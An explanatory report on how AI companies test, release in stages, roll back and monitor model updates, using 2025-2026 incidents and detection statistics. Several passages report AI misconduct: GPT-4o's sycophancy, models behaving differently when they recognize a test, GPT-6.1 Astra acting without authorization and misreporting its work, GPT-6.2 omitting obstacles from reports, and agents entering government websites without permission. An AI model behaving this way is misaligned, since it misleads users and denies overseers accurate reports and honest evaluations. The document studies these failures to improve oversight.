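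In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it had about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, the usefulness of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. Preserving the weights lets Anthropic bring a model back later but doesn't oblige it to keep the model available. OpenAI made no comparable promise about GPT-4o's weights in its announcement of the model's retirement.

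## How updates are tested, released in stages and reversed

A company that changes a model usually tests the new version privately, gives it to a small share of users, and expands the release if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked roughly this way before their failures of 2025. Anthropic ran benchmarks and spot checks, then released updates to small "canary" groups, while OpenAI's last step before launch was an A/B test. A full sequence has eight steps.

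| Step | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation on fixed tests | Losses in skills or behavior that the tests measure | Anything nobody thought to test |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Odd tone and unexpected habits | Rare faults, and effects that build up over weeks |
| Safety checks that can block a launch | Known dangers with a set limit | Harms that are not on the list |
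| A/B test | Changes in ratings and use | Faults that users like or don't notice |
| Canary release | Crashes, corrupted text, faults that appear only on live servers | Rare faults, and faults on hardware outside the canary |
| Gradual expansion | Faults too rare for the canary, or that appear only under heavy load | Subtle faults that nobody is measuring |
| Waiting period before the next expansion | Faults that need long sessions or repeated use | Harm that takes longer than the wait |
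| Rollback | Nothing, but it limits how long a fault lasts | Damage already done |

An A/B test and a canary release both give the new version to some users. Developers run an A/B test to find out whether people prefer the new version and a canary release to find out whether it is broken.

Passing many checks is less reassuring if they can all miss the same kind of fault. The Claude Code bug that discarded old reasoning got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that ran without a break would not have triggered it. A waiting period gives such a fault time to appear, but someone still has to connect the replies that show lost context with the release.

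### The arithmetic of small releases

If a fault affects a share q of conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent conversations is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations, a canary release of 3,000 conversations has about a 26% chance of including at least one instance of it. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 conversations. As a rule of thumb, the number of conversations needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the fault's rate.

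Expanding a release gradually reaches such numbers without exposing everyone at once. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, a standard work on running large software services, suggests starting with 0.1% of traffic and multiplying the share by ten every 24 hours. The next table applies that schedule to an invented service with ten million conversations a day. The fault again affects one conversation in 10,000, and one affected user in 100 complains.

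| Day | Share of traffic | Conversations | Expected faulty conversations | Expected complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Software that detected every faulty reply would almost certainly raise an alarm by the end of day 2, after about 11 bad conversations. A company that relied on complaints would have a one-in-three chance of reaching full release without receiving a complaint.

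The formula also assumes that conversations are independent of one another. If a fault depends on something in a user's account and affects one user in 10,000, and 300 people hold the 3,000 canary conversations, the chance of including an affected user is only 3%. And if a fault exists on just one kind of chip, a canary release on another kind will never reveal it, however many conversations the release includes. Two of Claude's bugs in 2025 occurred only on Google's TPUs.

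Google's book estimates that changes to live systems cause roughly 70% of outages, and it recommends the same remedies: release progressively, detect problems quickly and roll back safely. These remedies work well for ordinary software because many failures produce an error code, a crash or a delay, and a release system can halt automatically when those increase. A flattering reply, however, arrives on time and without an error. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process, which should work about as well as ordinary crash detection, but there is no equally simple test for bad advice.

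### When more data makes the wrong decision more likely

A larger sample helps only if the measure gets worse when the model does. In a hypothetical A/B test, users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the old version's rated replies and 63% of a new, more flattering version's. The flattering version comes out ahead about 67% of the time with 100 ratings per version, 92% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. More ratings reduce random noise but not users' preference for flattery, so the company becomes more confident that the worse version is better.

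This was the problem with the A/B test of April 2025, and making the test ten times larger would not have helped. The company needs a separate measure, such as how often the model agrees with false claims, and a rule that a bad result on that measure can stop the launch even if users are happy. The same problem can arise with coding agents. An agent that ignores limits on what it may do could finish more tasks, and a test that counts finished tasks would then favor it.

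### Testing on something closer to real use

Another weakness of offline tests is that models increasingly recognize them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test with the models' behavior in roughly comparable real Codex sessions.

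All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their performance depended on what they thought was being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the test's purpose, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was testing whether they would resist malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

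The gap between test and real use varied, so it would not cancel out, as a constant gap would, when a developer compared two versions for regressions. If two versions each respected warnings 85% of the time in real use and had gaps of 10 and 37 points, they would score 75% and 48% on the test, and the second would look like a serious regression. The study covers only six models and its matching was approximate, so it is better evidence that such gaps exist than of their exact size.

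One way to test an update before release is to run it on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method in which a candidate model writes new replies to past conversations. Researchers look for new kinds of misbehavior in the replies and count the known kinds to estimate how often each will occur. After the release, they can check those estimates against real traffic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, it finalized its predictions before looking at any real usage data.

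The method was most useful when behavior had changed. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that, for categories of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by at least half, the method was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts in 4 of 4. These samples are small, and a fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 11 tosses about 11% of the time. The better result is that models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely in the simulations as in real use.

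Simulation would have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update only if someone had been measuring flattery. It also can't show how a new model's replies change what people write next, because the users' messages were written to an older model. When an agent needs tools, the developer has to simulate the tools' responses too, and OpenAI warned that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

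Developers also have to interpret the results of realistic tests. GPT-5.5's system card reported tests on production-like traffic in which the model gave overconfident answers and pretended to be human more often, but fabricated tool results less often. OpenAI thought false positives might explain the bad results and planned to investigate. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, replied that a company without time to investigate has to assume the worst. That seems right for a serious danger, but doing so for every small regression would stop nearly all releases.

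Some faults appear only when people use a model for real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that employees' limited use of a long-running model had revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI says that improving the model on those tests also made it safer in use. The model had not reached the public, and the employees using it could report problems directly.

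### Rolling back a prompt, code or weights

| | Prompt | Code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or hours | Minutes on one system, days or weeks across several platforms | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Main risks | The restored wording may not suit a model or product that has changed since | Losing other fixes released at the same time; breaking services that depend on the new code | Overloading servers during the swap; losing improvements; running old weights with prompts written for new ones |
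| What may remain | Bad replies in open conversations | Faulty copies on partner clouds or users' computers | Saved memories, old conversations, and later models trained on the faulty model's output |

A rollback is safest when the old version is still compatible with the rest of the system. Developers tune prompts and harnesses for each new model, so a company that restores old weights may need to restore the old prompt too. The word limit in Claude Code shows the danger of a mismatch between prompt and model, since Anthropic wrote it for one model but applied it to others. The company has since told its engineers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they are meant for.

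Code rollbacks can fail because later software may already depend on the change being reversed. OpenAI's rollback in June 2024 caused failures in other parts of ChatGPT. Companies can lower this risk by releasing one change at a time and practicing rollbacks before they need them.

Fixes take longer to reach users through partner clouds. Anthropic's fix for misrouted Claude requests took about two weeks to reach every platform, and Amazon Bedrock was the last. Fixes to programs that run on users' computers are also delayed, because the fault remains on each computer until the user installs the corrected version.

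Even a complete rollback doesn't erase what the faulty version produced. Suppose a flattering model tells a user that their business plan is brilliant, and ChatGPT saves a note that the user is a gifted entrepreneur. The restored model will read that note in future conversations. If the user reopens the old chat, it will also read the praise there and may continue in the same tone. A developer could delete memories saved during the faulty period, but that would also remove useful ones, and some users would object. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the April 2025 rollback suggests that the company deleted any.

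### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early.

OpenAI did create the sycophancy tests, and it used them to measure the improvement it reported for GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 5.2 for GPT-5's main model and 4 for its thinking model, where lower is better, and both are far below GPT-4o's. OpenAI wrote and ran the tests itself, so outside checks are valuable. In mid-2025 Anthropic used an automated agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models, and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model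 except o3. Those results predate GPT-5, so they confirm the original problem but can't be used to judge whether the fix worked.

It's less clear how prominent these sycophancy tests have remained. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on hallucinations, deception and deployment simulation, but none of its sections on model safety, health or alignment has "sycophancy" in its heading. OpenAI may measure sycophancy under another name.

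It is hard to judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise of early testing, since it committed to this only "in some cases". GPT-5.6 had a limited preview before its general release, partly to find out whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. But thezvi reports in *GPT-5.6* that only people approved by the White House had access at first, so the release was staged but was not the opt-in trial for interested users that OpenAI had described.

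Anthropic made two sets of promises. In September 2025 it said it would develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on live production systems, and build better tools for investigating complaints. In April 2026, after the Claude Code failures, it promised to:

- run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt
- keep testing the effect of individual lines
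- use waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less intelligent
- have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public

Anthropic can be criticized more fairly for applying the lesson of 2025 too narrowly than for breaking the promises it made that year. It made those promises in response to faults in the serving stack, but the spring failures came from faults in the harness. Continuous tests that call the model directly could all have passed, so the promises were not necessarily broken just because Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce what users were reporting.

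Outsiders will find the 2026 promises hard to check, because they never see prompt edits that fail internal tests. Anthropic did publish one piece of evidence about its improved code review. It gave Claude the change that had caused the reasoning bug and the related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but it's a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company doesn't say how many false alarms the tool raises.

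### The release that OpenAI stopped

The best evidence that OpenAI kept its main promise came on 28 September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had become less likely to give up when a task became hard. But it sometimes acted without authorization, and tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks.

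Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization or on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI decided that these failures outweighed the gains, whereas in April 2025 it had let good test results outweigh its staff's doubts.

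OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that a week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. OpenAI might have released the same model in a quieter month. Still, the delay had a commercial cost, and it closely fits OpenAI's promise, since deception was one of the faults that the company had said would block a launch.

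Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that after stopping the release, OpenAI planned to keep the base model and give it more reinforcement learning. By the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI later said it had adopted safety requirements that might delay other launches, and Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of pre-training. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) stresses that neither company announced a general halt.

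The problem that had helped stop GPT-6.1 was not fully fixed in GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. A user might read that a job is finished without learning that part of it had failed. The card also reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes its similar scores less reassuring.

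OpenAI may have decided that the remaining fault was mild enough to accept, and GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1. But press reports describe GPT-6.1's failures without giving scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the model improved in those seven weeks or how much of the difference came from OpenAI changing what it was willing to release.

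## Why developers notice regressions late

Once a faulty change passes the pre-release checks, the developer has to notice it in live use. The exposure times below run from when the change went live to the first fix, based on dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published.

| Fault | Went live | First fix | Exposure time | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27–28 April | 3–4 days | About 3 days |
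| Grok's revived instructions | 7 July 2025, 11 PM | 8 July, 3:13 PM | 16 hours | Up to 13 hours |
| Claude: misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | Not published |
| Claude: output corruption | 25 August 2025 | 2 September (28 August for Opus models) | 8 days (3 for Opus models) | Not published |
| Claude: compiler fault in Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9–10 days | Not published |
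| Claude Code: lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Not published |
| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Not published |
| Claude Code: word limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | About 4 days |

For five of the eight faults, only the exposure time is known, and it can be much longer than the detection lag. For example, Anthropic spent part of the 34-day exposure reminding users about Claude Code's effort setting, but most stayed on medium.

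The table also includes only faults that somebody noticed and the developer acknowledged. Across all regressions, the typical lag is probably longer.

### How averages hide a fault

Suppose a model handles 80% of requests successfully, and a fault halves that to 40% on the requests it touches. If it touches 0.8% of traffic, as Claude's misrouting did at first, the average success rate falls by only 0.32 percentage points. To detect a drop from p₁ to p₂, a developer needs about this many graded requests from before the change and the same number from after it:

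n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common standards, a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

| Requests compared | Success rate with the fault | Graded requests per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% of it affected | 79.68% | About 247,000 |
| All traffic, 16% of it affected | 73.6% | About 680 |
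| Only the faulty servers | 40% | About 20 |

Misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. A modest test could have found a fault that severe, but would almost certainly have missed it weeks earlier, when it affected fewer requests. The amount of data needed to detect a drop in performance grows with the inverse square of the drop's size, so a fault that affects half as many requests takes about four times as much data to find.

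The last row suggests that comparing servers with one another is a better approach than collecting more data. But a company that checks 100 groups of servers at the 5% standard should expect about five false alarms even if all of them work. Lowering the chance of a false alarm to 0.05% per group raises the requirement to about 50 requests per group, or roughly 5,000 in total plus a baseline, which is still far below 247,000.

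*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team investigated its coding tool in October 2025, after weeks of complaints. The team ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them. It also looked for links between hourly user retention and features such as the model, software version and server cluster. Retention can be misleading, though, because the update that made GPT-4o flattering also made people more likely to return.

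Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which makes dilution worse. If a corrupted token would otherwise ruin an answer, but the model repairs the damage nine times in ten, the drop in the success rate is only a tenth as large, and detecting it takes about a hundred times as many samples. The user may still have waited longer or read a confusing passage, and a test that grades only the final answer won't measure either.

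### Contradictory reports and missing links

Users can notice faults that averages hide, but their reports are hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote that complaints about Claude's three overlapping bugs in 2025 pointed to no single cause. An engineer looking for one explanation could reasonably discount both reports of Thai characters in responses and reports of weak reasoning.

Complaints also arrive when nothing has changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that in the second half of 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and that OpenAI denied having significantly changed its models after release. If a service normally gets 900 to 1,100 complaints a day, a fault that adds 50 will not stand out.

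Developers outside AI also struggle to detect faults from user feedback. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* (2025), a study of an online service with about a billion users, found that much of the feedback reported no fault. Counting messages also could not identify every severe problem, because a severe fault may affect few people or give them little to say.

A clear rise in complaints does little to help developers find a regression if nobody connects it to a change. Negative reports about Claude spiked on 29 August 2025, the day a load-balancing change made the misrouting much worse. Anthropic's engineers knew that complaints were increasing, but they didn't immediately connect them to the change because it looked routine and they had no clear way to match complaints with recent releases.

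The Codex investigation shows how much developers may have to search. The team removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of code on or off for some users, and was removing another 80. It also reviewed over 100 code changes to the software that passes requests to the model. The only difference it found in how that software encoded requests was two extra line breaks, which were harmless.

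### Staff who see a different product

Developers' employees use their own products heavily, but they may not use the same version as the public. In spring 2026, many of Anthropic's staff used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features instead of the public one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug that discarded old reasoning. One was a message-queuing experiment on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version.

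Anthropic's promise to have more employees use the public build is a sensible but incomplete fix, because two people with the same build can still have different experiments switched on, and employees may not leave sessions idle the way customers do.

During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as outside users. Before that, neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown an obvious problem. Tibo concluded that no single large fault explained the complaints, so in this case the staff's experience may have been fairly accurate. The team did find several small faults and changes in how people used Codex. For example, long sessions had become more likely to fill the context window, and performance fell each time Codex summarized a conversation to free up space.

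Privacy rules also slow investigations. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers may know that something went wrong without seeing the prompt that triggered it. These limits are worth the delay, since many people tell chatbots things they would not want an engineer to read. A feedback button partly solves the problem because the user chooses to share the conversation, but submitted conversations are a biased sample, since someone pleased by a flattering answer has no reason to report it.

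### Obvious faults and public replies

A reader can recognize gibberish from a single reply, but noticing a subtle decline requires comparing many answers, because one mediocre answer doesn't show whether the model used to do better. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice with an automated summary, describes incomplete and malformed replies that lasted about 10.5 hours. The first fix for Claude's misrouting, which produced ordinary-looking text, took 30 days.

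In May 2026 OpenAI posted a notice that it was investigating reports of GPT-5.5 performing worse for some users, and it applied a mitigation about eight hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). Those eight hours don't include any time the fault was live before the notice, which could have been days.

A strange reply can also go undiagnosed if it's rare. Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence, such as from English to Korean. The cause was a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. The problem affected less than 0.25% of sessions, and the team found the cause only during the October investigation.

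The developer also has to decide that an oddity matters. OpenAI did not decide this when it first measured the rise in mentions of goblins. When it later tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees noticed the goblins immediately. By then they knew about the habit, and it had become stronger.

Bad replies from Grok on X were easier to notice because strangers could read them. Suppose one person in 100 who sees a bad reply reports it. A private reply has one reader, so the developer hears about one bad reply in 100. If 200 people read a public reply, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 87%. Readers can also compare replies to different people. In May 2025, this helped them quickly recognize that a remark about South Africa in an answer about baseball was part of a pattern.

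Public replies help developers find a regression sooner only when readers can see that something is wrong. A gradual shift in Grok's political answers would be much harder to spot in individual posts.

### Where ordinary monitoring falls short

Cloud companies' automated monitors mostly watch for failed requests and delays, which a fluent wrong answer doesn't cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services.

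| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents first reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among human reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate (undisclosed unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The monitors for AI services missed more incidents and raised more false alarms. Making a monitor more sensitive reduces missed incidents but increases false alarms. Human reports of AI incidents were false alarms less often than monitor reports, perhaps because a person had usually judged the problem worth a ticket.

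These figures cover June 2020 to February 2024, when nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. Most of the incidents were ordinary failures, and 10.7% of the severe ones the researchers studied closely involved poor answers. People often had to report invalid output themselves, so the gap for quality problems alone may be wider than the table suggests.

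### Tests that can tell a broken model from a working one

Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since built new tests and says they distinguish working implementations from broken ones more reliably, but it published no results for them.

Testers can make a comparison statistically stronger by giving both versions the same questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does this with McNemar's test for changes meant to make models run more efficiently. The tester ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. If the change did no harm, the remaining questions should split about evenly between those that only the old version got right and those that only the new one did.

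Suppose a model's score on 1,000 questions falls from 80% to 78% because it now fails 30 questions it used to pass and passes 10 it used to fail. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in the same direction, only about 0.1% of the time. If each version had instead answered a different set of 1,000 questions, chance would produce a drop of at least two points about 14% of the time. *When LLMs get significantly worse* reports a small loss of accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B that would occur by chance about once in 59,000 tests.

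Pairing works less well when the model's answers vary from run to run. If one answer in ten flips between right and wrong by chance, detecting the fault that affects 0.8% of traffic would take around 80,000 questions, each asked before and after the change. That is a third of the number needed without pairing. No statistical method can detect the fault if the tester sends every question to a healthy server.

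This is why Anthropic's promise to test continuously on production systems is important. Test questions that go through the live router can reach the faulty servers, and hourly results can show when a problem began. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) estimates that an hourly check for any change in a model's output would cost an average of $0.52 a year for each model at each host. But such a check doesn't show whether the change is for the worse, and graded tests of long coding tasks cost far more.

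### Adding up small signs

A continuous test produces a long series of results, and the developer has to decide when a few bad ones amount to a fault. Waiting for one terrible hour is slow, while reacting to every poor one wastes engineers' time. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for this kind of problem. It keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

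Here x_t is the number of failures in hour t, and k is an allowance set a little above the normal hourly number. The total rises when x_t is above k, falls when it is below k, and never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

For example, a company might send 100 test questions through its live service every hour and normally see about 20 failures. It sets k at 23 and the threshold at 17. In the first three hours there are 21, 18 and 24 failures, and the total is 0, 0 and then 1. A fault like the one above then begins to affect 16% of traffic, and the next five hours bring 27, 25, 28, 26 and 27 failures. The total climbs to 5, 7, 12, 15 and 19, which sets off the alarm in the fifth hour of the fault. No single hour stood out enough to reveal the fault reliably, since a rule that reacted to any hour with 28 or more failures would raise a false alarm about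 once in 30 hours.

CUSUM can't undo dilution. At 0.8% of traffic, the same fault would raise the average to 20.3 failures an hour, below the allowance of 23, so the total would keep falling back to zero. The company could lower the allowance, but it would have to either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and wait longer for an alarm. As *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, there is a minimum average delay for any rate of false alarms, and CUSUM approaches it when false alarms are rare.

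CUSUM approaches the theoretical minimum detection delay only if the developer has a good statistical description of normal and faulty output. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses the method within single replies to detect where a model starts making things up. A version based on a poorly fitting statistical model took 41 tokens to react, far longer than the minimum. There seem to be no published figures on how much sooner CUSUM detects regressions across a commercial chatbot's traffic.

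*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a monitor of live conversations can detect a shift that has nothing to do with the model, because users and their prompts change over time. If students return in September with harder questions, the failure rate may rise even though the developer changed nothing. Fixed test questions avoid this problem, but they gradually stop resembling what people ask.

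### Sorting what users report

Automated sorting could make user feedback more useful by setting aside complaints that describe no fault and grouping the rest by symptom. *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?* found that the topics of feedback were stable over time, which suggests that a system trained on old feedback should keep working on new feedback. The paper recommends combining feedback with the service's own performance measures.

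The best published example from an AI company is again Codex. OpenAI redesigned the tool's feedback command so engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. With better internal tools, the team began sorting more than 100 reports a day. Tibo credits the new command with helping engineers trace problems, but doesn't say how much time it saved or how many real faults the sorting missed.

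Tracing should at least help reports reach the right people sooner. Chen and colleagues found that 14.3% of AI incidents reported by people at Microsoft had to be moved to another team, compared with 9.3% of those reported by automated monitors. A monitor's report usually includes the name of the failing service, while a customer may know only that the answer was bad.

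## How outsiders test whether a model has changed

Users who think a model has got worse can't see its weights or the developer's release records, so they can only compare its current answers with their memory of earlier ones. In July 2023, when many people believed GPT-4 was declining, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and they were noticing more of its flaws.

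The work can also get harder without the user noticing. A coding tool that easily handled a request in a small program may fail at it a month later because the program has grown, and a longer conversation gives the model more to keep track of. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, someone who runs a consumer product built on a language model described announcing changes that had not gone live. Users immediately praised the return of the "missing" performance. The same person had sometimes made the product worse by accident, and found it nearly impossible to tell complaints about the real damage from the usual ones.

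Chance can also make a model seem worse when it hasn't changed. If a model fails one task in ten and 1,000 people each give it 20 tasks a day, about 43 of them will see five or more failures on any given day, and those are the people most likely to post about it. But users were right about Claude in 2025 and about Claude Code in 2026, so complaints are a reason to measure whether a model has changed.

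### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American repeated these figures in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

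One test of whether GPT-4 had changed between March and June asked it whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All of them were, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really do the task and no ability had been lost.

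Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to chance.

The March score is harder to reconcile with the reply. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must also have got about 70% of the composites right, so it wasn't "almost always" guessing prime. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes that were both above 30. About 95% of composites in the range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version could apparently spot the easy composites and guessed "prime" for the rest.

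Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that capability differs from behavior, because fine-tuning can suppress a capability without removing it. The revised figures support this. Chen and colleagues had asked both versions to think step by step, but the June GPT-4 did not follow the instruction, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The two versions were 32.9 points apart with the instruction but only 8.6 points apart without it, at 59.6% and 51.0%. Most of the fall therefore came from the newer version no longer writing out its reasoning.

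It was still a regression for anyone whose software relied on that prompt, and *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* acknowledges that the distinction would be little comfort to them. The study also compared two versions that OpenAI offered under separate dates, so it showed that an update can change behavior sharply, but it did not show that OpenAI had secretly altered a model while keeping its name.

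### Comparing samples of text

A test for secret changes shouldn't depend on one well-chosen task. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed comparing two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service under test and one from a reference. The reference can be the published weights running on the tester's own computer or the same service at an earlier date.

For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. Three averages of these counts give the statistic:

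D = (average within the reference) + (average within the service) − 2 × (average between the two)

Suppose the answers are 50 tokens long, and two answers from the same source match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different sources also match at 20, D is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0. If they match at only 15, D is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10.

D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, so the tester needs to know how large it gets by chance. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate D, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If only 20 of the random splits give a D at least as large as the original, the probability of getting such a result by chance is about 2%, and a tester using the common 5% standard would conclude that the sources differ.

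In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real difference about three times in four. The differences came from quantization and from watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text. The test also detected a change in a model fine-tuned on computer code, even though the prompts were passages from Wikipedia. Training on one subject evidently changes answers on others, so testers can detect an update without knowing what it was about.

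In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (addresses for calling a particular model) at nine companies offering Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Eleven of the 31 did, and each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of its Llama models differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, and the code is public.

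A model can change without getting worse. On a coding benchmark, the distance between two endpoints accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that a pass covers only the answers sampled, so it doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

### Reading the probabilities directly

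Detecting a small shift from sampled text takes many samples. Suppose an update lowers the probability of "Paris" as the first word of an answer from 84% to 83%. By the usual sample-size formula, a tester counting answers would need about 22,000 from each version to detect this reliably. Some APIs also report the logarithm of each likely token's probability. For "Paris", this value would fall from −0.174 to −0.186, and a tester could detect the drop with a handful of requests if the noise is small enough.

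Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. In the main experiments, each test used ten such requests from each version. The monitor averages each token's values before and after, then averages the sizes of the differences:

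S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(before) − ā_i(after)|

If the log-probabilities of three tokens move by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, S is 0.2. The test needs repeated requests because log-probabilities vary slightly with whatever else a server is processing. Randomly reassigning the requests to the two periods shows how large S gets by chance.

To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models. They scored each method by the probability that it gives an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

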